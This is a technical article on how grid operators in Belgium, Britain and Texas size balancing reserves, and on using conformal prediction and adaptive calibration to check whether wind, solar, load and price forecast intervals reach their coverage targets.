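| Downward, k-means | 1,362 MW | 99.90% | 1,053 MW | 99.89% |

The table doesn't justify De Vos and colleagues' strong conclusion that the daily methods achieve 99.9% "at any given moment in time". A fifth of a year is about 7,000 quarter-hours, so the fixed upward reserve fell short in about ten of them and the k-means reserve in about eight. One bad afternoon could reverse that difference. The nearest-neighbour method did no better than the fixed reserve in its own high-risk upward periods, when both achieved 99.84%.

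The researchers repeated the comparison at lower targets to get more misses, and left out plant failures. At 99%, k-means had a much clearer advantage in high-risk periods. This is better evidence, although their confidence intervals treat each period as independent, and consecutive quarter-hours often share the same forecast error.

A harder problem is that the test sorts periods by the model's own estimate of risk. If the model rates a dangerous day as safe, that day goes into the low-risk group or the untabulated middle, where thousands of ordinary quarter-hours dilute its misses. Sorting by a variable the model does not produce, such as forecast wind speed, would make the test fairer.

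### Minimum levels under the learned estimate

Elia's current target is 99%, which allows ten times as many misses as the 99.9% in the proof of concept. Elia sets the reserve to the highest of the learned estimate and two minimum levels. One minimum is the dimensioning incident. The other is the reserve that would have covered 99% of past imbalances, including those in the periods that Elia removes before training. This second minimum satisfies the 99% rule by itself, so a learned estimate that is too low cannot take the reserve below the legal level.

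According to Elia's explanatory note, the learned estimate for upward reserves is typically below these minimums. This is expected after the move to 99%. Even five nuclear units, each in failure 0.15% of the time, would be in failure only about 0.7% of the time in total, too little by itself to raise the 99th percentile to 1 GW. The largest single loss therefore often determines the upward reserve, and a better or worse learned model would make little difference. Much of the upward saving in the proof of concept may also not apply under the current rules.

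The largest-loss rule adds a lot of protection. In 2018, 1% of Belgium's imbalances exceeded about 400 MW in one of the two directions. A reserve of that size would have met the 99% rule for that direction but covered less than half the loss of a large nuclear unit. In a thesis, Colpani (2026) applied eight sizing methods to the same data. The requirements for the slower reserves ranged from about 424 MW to over 1,700 MW and tended to be higher under probabilistic methods that used the largest loss as a minimum.

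The downward reserve depends more on machine learning. Its minimum is set by the largest single loss, a failure of Nemo Link while Belgium is exporting, which would leave the country with a surplus. When Elia expects to import over the link, it drops this minimum, and the learned estimate often sets the reserve. But Elia has to size the reserve before the market settles the direction of flow, so it uses another machine-learned forecast to predict it. If the predicted flow is under 50 MW either way, Elia plans for both directions.

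Between August 2020 and March 2021, 92% of the definite forecasts gave the correct direction, and 3% of all forecasts were too uncertain to use. When the model wrongly predicts import, Elia may hold too little downward reserve to cover a failure of the cable. An assurance case for the downward reserve therefore has to include the flow forecast, and preferably count its errors separately for import and export.

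### Storms, unfamiliar days and neighbours

The learned method may perform worst in conditions that are rare in its data. The nearest-neighbour step always returns 3,500 records, about 5% of the data or 36 days' worth, even if few of them resemble tomorrow. If the past two years contain only two days of severe cold, at most 192 of those records can come from them. The rest will come from milder weather, so the estimate will probably be too low. Using fewer neighbours would match the day more closely, but a 99th percentile estimated from a few hundred records is unreliable.

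De Vos and colleagues raise a related concern about extraordinary conditions such as a solar eclipse. Day-ahead conditions also leave much of the imbalance unexplained, so more data will not necessarily solve the problem.

Elia's reserve calculation excludes the shutdown of offshore wind turbines in severe storms. The turbines shut down to avoid damage, and many can stop at once because Belgium's wind farms are close together. Elia does not count this as a plant failure or as the largest single loss because storms are predictable at least a few hours ahead, which gives the companies that sell the wind power time to arrange replacements. If they do not arrange enough, Elia can issue a warning and start additional plants. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but a claim that Elia's reserve covers 99% of imbalances is not evidence that the grid can handle a storm. That part of the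 assurance case depends on the storm forecast, the companies' response and the availability of the extra plants.

Elia can also count reserve shared with neighbouring operators, up to 30% of the largest upward loss. Such arrangements can fail when the lender needs its power back, as TVA did during Winter Storm Elliott. Elia (2023) proposed requiring an extra 250 MW of upward reserve in Belgium whenever markets were tight in the countries it shares reserve with.

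### Approval, fallbacks and performance reports

When reserves were sized yearly, CREG approved both the method and the resulting reserve. It now approves only the method, and the software produces new figures every day without the regulator seeing them first. The published rules partly make up for this by specifying the number of clusters and neighbours, the software library and the random seed. Elia also replaced a random simulation of plant failures with an exact calculation, so the same inputs always give the same result. An engineer can look up the past records behind any estimate, which is harder to do with a neural network.

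Elia must hold a public consultation before it changes the rules. It accepted comments on the December 2024 proposal until 30 January 2025 (Elia, 2024). Regulators can also force changes. CREG wanted the minimum based on past imbalances to account for netting, in which neighbouring operators cancel out opposite imbalances. Netting can lower that minimum. Elia disagreed with CREG's reading of the law but accepted the change, mainly because it expected no practical effect in the short term. It still opposed netting in the learned part.

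If the combined method fails for technical reasons, Elia uses nearest neighbours alone. If that fails too, it uses a fixed distribution that it updates every month. These fallbacks cover missing data and software faults. The rules contain no similar fallback for a day unlike any in the record, when the software runs normally but its estimate may be poor. Elia could guard against this by measuring how far tomorrow's conditions are from their nearest neighbours and adding reserve when the distance is unusually large.

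New models can also run in parallel before anyone relies on them. For the automatic reserve, Elia planned to publish the model's daily results from July to September 2024 while still buying a fixed 117 MW. Three summer months test the software well but cannot show how the model performs in winter.

Once a method is in use, Elia sends CREG monthly and yearly reports on the imbalance that remains after it has activated reserves. In 2018, before Elia began sizing the upward reserve daily, the remaining imbalance exceeded the wider of two limits in 614 quarter-hours, while the target allowed 1,752. These figures measure how well the grid stayed in balance, but they are weaker evidence about the reserve calculation, because help from neighbours or spare plants can keep the remaining imbalance small even when the reserve is too small.

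The rules do not require Elia to report coverage separately for different kinds of weather. However, in its summer 2026 outlook, Elia (2026) found that large forecast errors or outages could leave it without enough downward flexibility, typically on spring and summer weekends with low demand, little wind and strong sun. It expected to cover the gap with last-resort measures. Under its December 2024 proposal, Elia would curtail solar and wind output first when it uses its final emergency measure against a surplus. Coverage on sunny weekends would be a more useful test of the downward reserve than a yearly average.

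## Two British wind farms: prediction intervals that fail in high wind

Elia checks its reserve against past imbalances, so its 99% applies only to a past period. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, guarantees the coverage of future prediction intervals under one assumption, whichever model made the forecast. But it guarantees only marginal coverage, which is the average over all conditions. At two British wind farms, intervals with almost exactly 90% coverage overall contained the outcome only about 55% of the time when the wind was strong and the weather forecast had missed it.

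### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version of the method needs a forecasting model and some past cases left out of its training data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets out the steps.

1. Divide the past data into two parts. Train the model on one part and keep the other, the calibration set, aside.
2. Give each case in the calibration set a score for how wrong the forecast was. The usual score is the size of the error, |y − f|, where y is the realised value and f the forecast.
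3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of misses. Call this score q.
4. For a new forecast f, use the interval from f − q to f + q.

Suppose the calibration set holds 19 errors from a wind farm and the target coverage is 90%, so α is 0.1. The required rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the three largest errors are 12, 15 and 22 MW, the 18th smallest is 15 MW. A forecast of 40 MW then gets an interval from 25 to 55 MW.

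The guarantee comes from ranking tomorrow's error together with the 19 old ones. If the 20 errors are exchangeable, tomorrow's is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the outcome whenever tomorrow's error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model, although a poor model makes larger errors and so gets wider intervals.

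The formula also gives the minimum number of scores needed for a coverage target. For 99% coverage, the rank 0.99 × (n + 1) is higher than n when n, the number of scores, is below 99, so no finite interval has the coverage guarantee.

### Why weather breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability means that the order of the errors carries no information, which is not true of wind forecasts. The error at 18:00 resembles the error at 17:30 because the forecast put the same weather front in the wrong place. Errors also tend to be larger in windy months. If an operator calibrates on a calm summer and then forecasts a stormy autumn, the new errors will tend to rank among the largest of the summer errors, and the intervals will miss more than 10% of outcomes.

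Dependence between neighbouring errors does limited harm if there is enough data. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, analysed series whose statistical behaviour stays constant over time. For a model trained on separate data that uses only current inputs, they proved that the loss of coverage is at most

τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ),

where τ is any gap between observations and β(τ) measures the dependence that remains across that gap. If dependence has practically vanished after two days, or 96 half-hours, the loss is at most about 10 percentage points with 1,000 half-hourly scores and 1 point with 10,000. These are worst cases. The bound does not apply when the behaviour of the series itself changes, as it does between seasons or after a wind farm replaces its turbines.

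Even a valid guarantee is probabilistic, so coverage in any one year will differ from 90% by chance. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) show in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* that dependence over time changes the size of these differences. A tester who treats half-hours as independent may therefore mistake a chance deviation for a fault, or overlook a real fault.

### Correcting a model's own intervals

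An interval of f ± 15 MW is equally wide in calm and stormy weather. Many forecasting models already produce intervals that vary in width, but with no guarantee that the coverage is right. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, keep the model's interval and correct it. If the model's interval runs from ℓ to u, the score is

s = max(ℓ − y, y − u).

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, positive if the outcome falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside. For an interval from 30 to 50 MW, an outcome of 55 MW scores +5 and an outcome of 42 MW scores −8. The method ranks the scores as before and changes the interval to [ℓ − q, u + q]. If q is 3, the interval becomes 27 to 53 MW. If the model's intervals have been too wide, q is negative and the interval shrinks.

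The ranking argument gives the same guarantee as before. If no two scores are equal, coverage also exceeds the target by no more than 1/(n + 1), so the intervals aren't needlessly wide on average. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues, the average width was 2.91 with the simple method and 1.99 with the new one, and both had about 91% coverage.

For a grid operator, the method has two weaknesses. It adds the same number of megawatts to every interval, because it calculates a single q from all the calibration cases. It also treats misses above and below the interval alike, so most of the 10% of outcomes that fall outside could be on one side. Romano and colleagues offer a variant that calibrates the two ends separately, which would suit an operator that buys upward and downward reserve separately.

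### The British test

In *The Cost of Coverage*, Somers (2026) applied this correction at two onshore wind farms. Kelmarsh, in the English East Midlands, has six turbines and a capacity of 12.3 MW. Penmanshiel, in the south of Scotland, has 14 turbines and a capacity of 28.7 MW. The test period was nearly all of 2024 at Kelmarsh and late March to December 2023 at Penmanshiel. Forecasts were made 30 minutes, three hours and 24 hours ahead, with a target coverage of 90%.

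Somers compared six forecasters:

- persistence, which assumes that output will stay at its latest value;
- ARIMA, a classical statistical model that extrapolates from recent output;
- boosted decision trees that predict quantiles directly, similar to the model Elia uses for its automatic reserve;
- a bootstrap ensemble, which combines models trained on different random samples of the data;
- TabPFN, a large pre-trained model for data in tables;
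- a power curve that converts 31 runs of an American weather model into wind output.

The test reproduced the delays of real operation. Weather forecasts became available six hours after their nominal time. The models were due for retraining every 30 days, and Somers dropped any training case whose outcome an operator would not yet have known. Each calibration score stayed in a queue until its outcome arrived. Studies that skip these steps let information from the future into the forecast, which can make it look better than it would be in use.

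The calibration set held the latest scores, up to a maximum of 1,000. Kelmarsh produced fewer than 6,000 scored forecasts in 11 months, so 1,000 scores cover about two months. In early autumn, most of them would come from summer.

### Overall coverage and the Winkler score

Before calibration, two of the six models gave day-ahead prediction intervals that were too narrow. Intervals from the boosted trees, which predict quantiles directly, contained 83% of outcomes at Kelmarsh and 78% at Penmanshiel. Those from the bootstrap ensemble, which learns from resampled data, contained 84% at both. The other four models' intervals contained between 89% and 94%. Calibration brought coverage close to 90% for all six.

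To find out what this cost, Somers used the Winkler score, which combines the width of an interval with a penalty for missing:

W = (u − ℓ) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, or zero if it is inside).

A lower score is better. At a 90% target, each megawatt of interval width adds 1 to the score, and each megawatt by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20. The interval from 25 to 55 MW scores 30 if the outcome is 50 MW, and 30 + 20 × 5 = 130 if the outcome is 60 MW.

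Raising the upper end by 1 MW adds 1 to the score for the extra width and reduces the expected penalty by 20 times the probability that the outcome is above the new upper end. These effects are equal when that probability is 5%, so the average score is best when 5% of outcomes fall above the interval and 5% below. Near this point, the extra width and the avoided penalties almost cancel, so a moderate correction to coverage changes the score little.

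Calibration improved or maintained the Winkler score in 30 of 36 comparisons and worsened it by less than 0.3% in the other six. The intervals changed more than the scores did. At Penmanshiel, the bootstrap ensemble's day-ahead interval widened from 45% to 56% of the farm's capacity, while its score improved only from 0.83 to 0.82. An operator who bought reserve to match the interval would pay for that extra width. Rules that adapt the target as errors arrive helped mainly for forecasts 30 minutes ahead. For day-ahead forecasts, even the best of these rules did slightly worse than ordinary calibration.

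### Coverage by wind speed

Overall coverage is a weighted average, so good coverage in common conditions can make up for poor coverage in rare ones. If a tenth of hours have 55% coverage and the rest have 94%, the total is

0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 94% = 90.1%.

Somers divided the day-ahead forecasts by forecast wind speed, which an operator knows in advance, into low wind (under 5 metres per second), average wind (5 to 11) and high wind (over 11). The table gives coverage in per cent, with Kelmarsh first and Penmanshiel second. "Pooled" calibration computes one correction from all the scores, while calibration "by regime" computes a separate correction for each range.

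| Forecaster | All hours, uncalibrated | High wind, uncalibrated | High wind, pooled | High wind, by regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89 / 92 | 67 / 80 | 75 / 81 | 87 / 91 |
| ARIMA | 92 / 92 | 45 / 65 | 53 / 65 | 88 / 88 |
| Boosted trees | 83 / 78 | 81 / 77 | 89 / 86 | 88 / 90 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 84 / 84 | 73 / 63 | 87 / 79 | 89 / 91 |
| TabPFN | 90 / 92 | 89 / 92 | 89 / 90 | 88 / 90 |
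| Weather-model power curve | 92 / 94 | 90 / 90 | 93 / 90 | 90 / 92 |

ARIMA is the clearest example of a misleading average. Its uncalibrated intervals covered 92% of outcomes at Kelmarsh, above the 90% target, but only 45% in high wind. The average was high because the intervals were far too wide in low wind, where they covered 99%. Pooled calibration helped little, because it narrowed the intervals in response to overall coverage that was already above the target.

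Calibrating by regime brought every forecaster's coverage in high wind to between 87% and 92%. It also made the intervals 2% to 4% narrower on average than pooled calibration did, because it could shrink them in calm weather and widen them only where necessary.

The gain depends heavily on the forecaster, though. TabPFN and the power curve already had about 90% coverage in high wind without any calibration. After pooled calibration, ARIMA still had by far the lowest coverage in high wind, at 53% and 65%. Somers reports that calibration by regime cut the energy outside the intervals in high wind by over 40% compared with pooled calibration. That figure combines all six forecasters, and the weakest had the most to gain, so the improvement would probably be smaller at a wind farm with a good forecaster.

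### When the weather forecast misses the wind

An operator can group hours only by forecast wind speed. To test the effect of errors in that forecast, Somers compared it with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. In 16% of the periods when wind was high in ERA5, the weather model had forecast average wind. Coverage in those periods fell to about 55%, whether the intervals were uncalibrated, pooled or calibrated by regime.

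Calibration by regime cannot help with the windy hours that the forecast missed, because it puts them in the average-wind group, where ordinary hours far outnumber them. These hours also hardly affect overall coverage. If a tenth of all hours were windy, the missed ones would make up 1.6% of the total, and raising their coverage from 55% to 90% would add less than 0.6 points to the overall figure. Some of the forecast errors in these hours were small, such as a forecast of 10.5 metres per second and an actual wind of 11.5, so coverage was probably below 55% in the hours when the forecast was badly wrong.

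Somers chose the hours behind the 55% figure because the weather forecast had turned out too low. Even perfect intervals would have less than 90% coverage in hours chosen that way, so the figure is not evidence that the calibration was faulty. But such hours do occur, and the wind group gives the operator no warning of them. An assurance case therefore has to include the accuracy of the weather forecast and the measures available after a miss. Somers suggests replacing the fixed groups with probabilities. If 10 of the 31 weather runs showed high wind, for example, the calibration could give the windy cases about a third of the weight.

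Over 90% of the energy missed in high wind was above the interval. Unexpected wind power creates a surplus, which is usually a milder problem than a shortage but still matters for downward reserve like Elia's and for the lines that carry the power away. Wind that fails to arrive is more dangerous. On 8 January 2025, a shortfall in forecast wind helped push British balancing prices to £2,900 per MWh. Somers's figures for missed energy cover only hours when the wind was actually high, so they are little help in judging the risk of a shortfall. The Winkler score doesn't help either, because it doesn't account for the direction of a miss or whether the miss would overload a line.

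The study is also limited to two small onshore farms, while an operator needs intervals for the combined output of many. Errors at distant farms partly cancel, but mistiming one storm can cause errors across a whole region. Somers excluded periods when turbines were stopped or held back, which happens most often in high wind. The results therefore describe the power the wind could have produced, and the grid may have received less.

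### Why no method can guarantee coverage in every condition

Ideally, the intervals would have 90% coverage for every possible combination of wind speed, temperature and time of day. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that rules this out. If a method guarantees conditional coverage at practically every point, for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals must have infinite expected width. A wind farm's output has physical limits, so the practical equivalent is an interval from near zero to near full capacity.

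The reason is that exact conditions almost never repeat. An operator may have no past case with a forecast of exactly 11.37 metres per second and the same temperature and wind direction. Cases at 11.36 are useful evidence only if similar conditions produce similar errors. That is usually a reasonable assumption, but a method that must work for every distribution cannot make it, because under some distributions the errors at 11.37 are completely different from those at 11.36.

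A weaker aim is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of hours, however one defines the group. An operator can achieve this by raising the overall target to 99%. Misses then make up at most 1% of all hours, so even if they all fell in the same tenth, that tenth would still have 90% coverage. In general, keeping the miss rate to α in every group with a share of at least δ requires an overall miss rate of αδ. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this with substantially narrower intervals. By the same arithmetic, a Belgian reserve that covered 99% of a past year covered at least 90% of the worst tenth of it.

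The theorem does not rule out calibration by regime, which aims only for average coverage within each group. The operator fixes a short list of groups in advance and calculates a separate q from the errors in each. The ranking argument works within a group as before, if the errors in that group are exchangeable. Somers's high-wind group includes everything from 11 metres per second up to a severe storm, so coverage in the storm could be poor even if the group as a whole reaches 90%.

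### Choosing and checking the groups

Smaller groups match the conditions more closely but contain fewer scores. If 50 of 1,000 scores come from windy hours, the method takes the 46th smallest of the 50. Even with independent errors, coverage would vary by about 4 percentage points (one standard deviation) from one calibration set to another, compared with 1 point for all 1,000 scores. The real variation would be larger because windy half-hours are concentrated in a few storms. For a 99% target, 50 scores would be too few. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) gives a general bound with a similar pattern, in which the possible coverage error within a group is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data.

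Some groups have too little data even in a large dataset. Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, used four years of data from all the Belgian offshore wind farms, but left out winds strong enough to make turbines shut down because there were too few observations. Elia also excludes these storms from its reserve calculation.

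Finer groups can also be worse in practice. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (Gangwar, Bains and Brahma, 2026) compares calibrating solar forecasts by hour of the day with calibrating them by hour and season together, at four sites. The finer division worsened the Winkler score by 8% to 12% and left the coverage gap between the best- and worst-covered seasons at about 3.1 points.

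The tester also has to choose groups, and may overlook the one that matters. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose training a second model to predict whether each outcome will fall inside its interval, using conditions such as wind speed and season. If coverage really is 90% everywhere, no model can do better than predicting a 90% chance every time. A model that does better on data it was not trained on has therefore found conditions in which coverage is wrong. The size of its advantage gives a cautious estimate of how uneven coverage is.

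This would be a useful check on Elia's method, whose published test grouped periods by the model's own estimate of risk. If the check finds nothing, though, its model may be too weak or have too few storms to learn from. Braun and colleagues also assume independent test cases, so a tester should not split any storm between the training and test data.

### Solar power and electricity prices

Evidence from much larger systems suggests that Somers's result extends beyond two wind farms. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction*, Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025) tested day-ahead solar forecasts for three American grid operators in 2019. The forecasts came from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, and their 90% intervals for total solar output covered 82% of outcomes at MISO, 81% at SPP and 78% at ERCOT. Pooled calibration raised coverage to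 93%, 90% and 89%.

In a test with an 80% target, however, intervals from pooled calibration contained the outcome less than 80% of the time in the early morning and evening, and more than 80% of the time around midday. Low coverage in the evening is a problem because other plants have to replace the falling solar output then, and PJM's steam plants could not do so fast enough on 29 June 2026.

Moradi and colleagues then gave more weight to past cases with similar conditions, such as time since sunrise and forecast cloud. Two of their three versions use k-means and nearest neighbours, as Elia does. The weighting widened the intervals in the morning and evening, often narrowed them at midday, and brought coverage close to the target throughout the day. At MISO, the best weighted version cut the Winkler score at the 90% target by a quarter, whereas pooled calibration had left it unchanged.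 But the method assumes that the operator can recognise the relevant conditions in advance. This is easier for solar power, because the time of day is always known, than for wind that the weather model has missed.

British electricity prices are a harder case. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested day-ahead forecasts over a full year. A standard statistical benchmark had 89.3% coverage, the closest to the 90% target of any model they assessed, but only 6% coverage in hours when the price exceeded £200 per MWh. Conformal calibration corrected overall coverage but raised coverage in the expensive hours to only 19%, because it applied one correction to all hours without accounting for when a price spike was likely.

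Combining several models worked better, with intervals that contained the actual price in 65% of the expensive hours. Most of that gain came from adding a quantile regression forest, which builds its intervals from prices in the training data, including past spikes. It cannot predict a price higher than any in that data, which would be a serious weakness in an unprecedented event.

These percentages are uncertain because Britain had only 52 hours above £200 in 2025. That makes 6% about three hours, and many of the 52 probably fell on the same few days. Agrawal and O'Sullivan also warn against judging forecasts only on extremes identified afterwards.

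## Texas: keeping reserve requirements reliable as the grid changes

Conformal calibration sets tomorrow's margin from past errors, so it can fail when the grid that produced those errors has changed. The Texas grid is changing quickly. In each of the six weeks from late July 2026, ERCOT's weekly average peak demand exceeded the record set in 2023 (DiGangi, 2026, *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*). ERCOT (2025) also expects to need more reserve as wind and solar serve a larger share of demand. The French lockdown of 2020 was an earlier and more abrupt example of the problem. One remedy is to keep adjusting the reserve according to how often it has fallen short. Statisticians have proved that this brings the average miss rate towards its target however the grid changes, and the method has been tested on four years of ERCOT data.

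### The French lockdown of 2020

France closed non-essential businesses in mid-March 2020 and ordered people to stay at home from 17 March. Demand fell, and the weekday pattern of demand came to resemble a Saturday's. Models trained on earlier years kept forecasting too much demand. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, who worked at the power company EDF, compared the usual type of model there with versions that adapt as new data arrive. The usual type is an additive model, which sums the separate effects of temperature, time of year, recent demand and other factors. The table gives each model's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

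| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, not adapted | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, constant coefficients | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients and a break on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Additive model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
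| Additive model treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

A Kalman filter multiplies each effect in the model by a coefficient and revises the coefficients after every forecast error. How much it revises them depends on how much the user assumes they can change from one step to the next. A filter that assumed constant coefficients based its estimates on years of old data, and in the first month it did no better than the model it was meant to correct. For the best filter, Obst and colleagues manually marked 16 March as a break, which let the coefficients change much more from that day on. Data centres arrive gradually, so they are not as easy to mark in this way as a national lockdown.

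Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers also transferred the changes in Italian demand to the French model. Over the first two days this cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and the adjustment then made the French forecasts less accurate.

The Saturday model was poor by itself, but it improved the combination because it underestimated demand while the others overestimated it. Even so, the combination's error in the first month was twice its normal level. An operator would probably have done somewhat worse, because Obst and colleagues used actual temperatures and added the Saturday model after seeing how demand had changed.

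### Adaptive conformal inference

The French methods correct the forecast itself. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts only the margin around it. Split conformal prediction uses a fixed acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%, to choose a quantile of past scores. The adaptive version keeps α as its target but chooses the quantile using a working level that moves up and down.

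Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, applied the method to reserves. For each day d:

1. A quantile model estimates a range for the net-load forecast error in every hour.
2. The method widens or narrows this range by the 1 − α<sub>d</sub> quantile of recent scores, where α<sub>d</sub> is the working level. The upper end of the range becomes the upward reserve and the lower end the downward reserve.
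3. After the day is over, the operator calculates M<sub>d</sub>, the share of hours in which the error was outside the range.
4. The operator updates the working level:

α<sub>d+2</sub> = α<sub>d+1</sub> + γ(α − M<sub>d</sub>).

Too many misses lower the working level, which selects a higher quantile and so a larger reserve. The step size γ controls how fast the level changes.

The update skips a day because of ERCOT's timetable. Inputs for Tuesday's day-ahead market are due at 10 a.m. on Monday, before Monday's results are complete. Wednesday's reserve is therefore the first that Monday's misses can affect.

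With a target of 10% and the test's step size of 0.005, the corrections are small. If 12 of Monday's 24 hours are misses, the working level falls by 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, from 0.100 to 0.098. Wednesday's reserve then uses the 90.2% quantile instead of the 90%. Adding Monday's large errors to the record of past scores also raises the quantile a little. In a storm like Elliott, misses on 23 December would not have changed the reserve until Christmas Day, after both of PJM's emergency days.

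A larger step size reacts faster but makes the reserve swing more from day to day, and it may still react too slowly. Wang (2026), in *Mobility-safe adaptive reserve certification for EV-hydrogen-bus-building resilience hubs*, used a step size of 0.2 in a small simulation of a building's energy demand as it shifted from summer to winter. In the second half of the test, adaptive calibration covered 83.1% of outcomes and fixed calibration covered 68.7%, both below the 90% target.

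### What the theorem guarantees

The proof starts by adding up the updates for days 1 to D. Every intermediate working level cancels, which leaves

α<sub>D+2</sub> − α<sub>2</sub> = γ(Dα − Σ M<sub>d</sub>).

Rearranging gives the average miss rate over the D days:

average miss rate = α + (α<sub>2</sub> − α<sub>D+2</sub>) / (γD).

This identity is exact, and it requires no assumptions about the weather, the forecasting model or the grid. To get a guarantee from it, one also needs a limit on how far the working level can move. If the level falls below zero, the method sets an infinite reserve, so misses stop and the level rises again. If it goes above one, the range is empty, every hour counts as a miss and the level falls. With the two-day delay, Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues show that the level stays between −2γ(1 − α) and 1 + 2γα. They conclude that the average miss rate differs from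 the target by at most

(max{α<sub>2</sub>, 1 − α<sub>2</sub>} + 2γ) / (γD).

If the level starts at 0.1, the bound for the 731-day test is 0.91 / (0.005 × 731), or about 25 percentage points either side of the target. Under the theorem, the average miss rate could therefore be as high as 35%, while the observed rate was within a percentage point of 10%. Reducing the bound to one point would take 18,200 days, or about 50 years. A step size ten times larger would reduce it to 2.7 points over the 731 days, but would make the reserve less stable. The extra day of delay adds only about 0.1 points to the bound.

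However, the parts of the theorem give a much tighter limit on excess misses, the dangerous kind of error. The working level starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.009, so by the identity, misses can exceed the target by at most 0.109 / 3.655, or 3 points. The average miss rate over the test therefore could not have been above 13%. The 25-point figure allows for the level drifting up towards one, which happens when there are too few misses and the reserve is larger than necessary.

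The 13% limit depends on the infinite reserve that the method sets when the level drops below zero, which no operator can buy. If the operator caps the reserve at what the market can supply, misses may continue and the level may keep falling. The identity would still be true, but it would no longer guarantee the limit. Until the level drops below zero, the method can widen the model's range only by as much as the largest score in its record. In the ERCOT test, the record covered the latest 100 days, so the margin during a December storm would be based mostly on autumn data.

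Operators can also use the identity for monitoring. If the working level has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08 after 731 days, the average miss rate has been 0.02 / 3.655, or about half a percentage point, above the target. An operator could also find this gap by counting misses, but it is hard to notice in daily results, while a one-fifth drop in the working level is easier to see. A level close to zero would be a reason to check the forecast itself for a fault.

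### Good averages and bad days

The theorem covers the average over the whole period and places no limit on any single day.

In *Local Matters*, Sanchela and Anand (2026) studied coverage over short periods. In one of their examples, an uncalibrated wind forecast covered 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 time steps but only 54.7% in selected 24-hour windows. Adaptive calibration did not remove the problem. When they abruptly increased the noise in a simulated series, adaptively calibrated forecasts covered only 70% to 72% of the next 180 values, against a target of 90%.

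They also tested adaptive calibration on nine series of wind, solar and hydropower output. Overall coverage was between 88% and 91%, but only 48% to 68% of windows of 24 observations reached 90%. A window reaches 90% only if it contains at most two misses, so even if misses occurred independently 10% of the time, only 56% of windows would qualify. The average shortfall below 90% is more informative. In the four German wind series it was 3 to 4 points, compared with about 2.5 points for independent misses, so misses in these series cluster only moderately.

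Sanchela and Anand propose giving more weight to misses that occur during bad stretches. In the German series, this raised the share of windows that reached 90% coverage from 62–68% to 71–80%. But it also raised overall coverage to 92–94% and made the intervals 11–13% wider, so at least part of the improvement came from the extra width.

Guarantees for short periods need stronger assumptions. An early result by Gibbs and Candès required a shift of known size, data from a particular type of random process, and a forecasting model that was never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes all three conditions as unrealistic and replaces the early result with a more general bound. The ERCOT test would violate the third condition because it refits the model every month.

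### The ERCOT test

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues used hourly data from 2022 to 2025. They calculated forecast net load from the last ERCOT forecasts of demand, wind and solar published before 10 a.m. on the previous day. They then used boosted decision trees to estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles of the net load forecast error, with these forecasts, the hour, the day of the week and the time of year as inputs. They fixed all their choices using data from 2022 and 2023, then ran the test continuously through 2024 and 2025. They simulated the reserves, and ERCOT did not buy any using this method.

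The target was 90% coverage, with 5% of hours missed in each direction. In the table, an upward miss is an hour when net load exceeded the forecast by more than the upward reserve.

| Method | Downward misses | Upward misses | Coverage | Average reserve, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 4.95% | 9.27% | 85.79% | 7,535 MW |
| Recalibrated on the latest 100 days | about 3.3% | about 6.4% | over 90% | 8,520 MW |
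| Adaptive, one working level | about 3.3% | about 6.4% | over 90% | 8,542 MW |
| Adaptive, one level per direction | 4.60% | 4.85% | 90.55% | 8,571 MW |
| Adaptive, one level per direction and hour of day | 4.67% | 4.96% | 90.37% | 8,771 MW |

Even with monthly retraining, the uncalibrated reserve had upward misses, the more dangerous kind, in about 1,600 of the 17,544 hours, nearly twice the intended number.

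A single working level corrected total coverage but left about twice as many upward misses as downward ones, because it counts all misses together. The directional method keeps separate scores and a separate working level for each direction, each with its own 5% target. It reduced upward misses to 4.85%, mainly by moving reserve from the downward to the upward side, and used only 29 MW more reserve than the single level. The targets can differ, so an operator more worried about shortages than surpluses could choose 2% upward and 8% downward.

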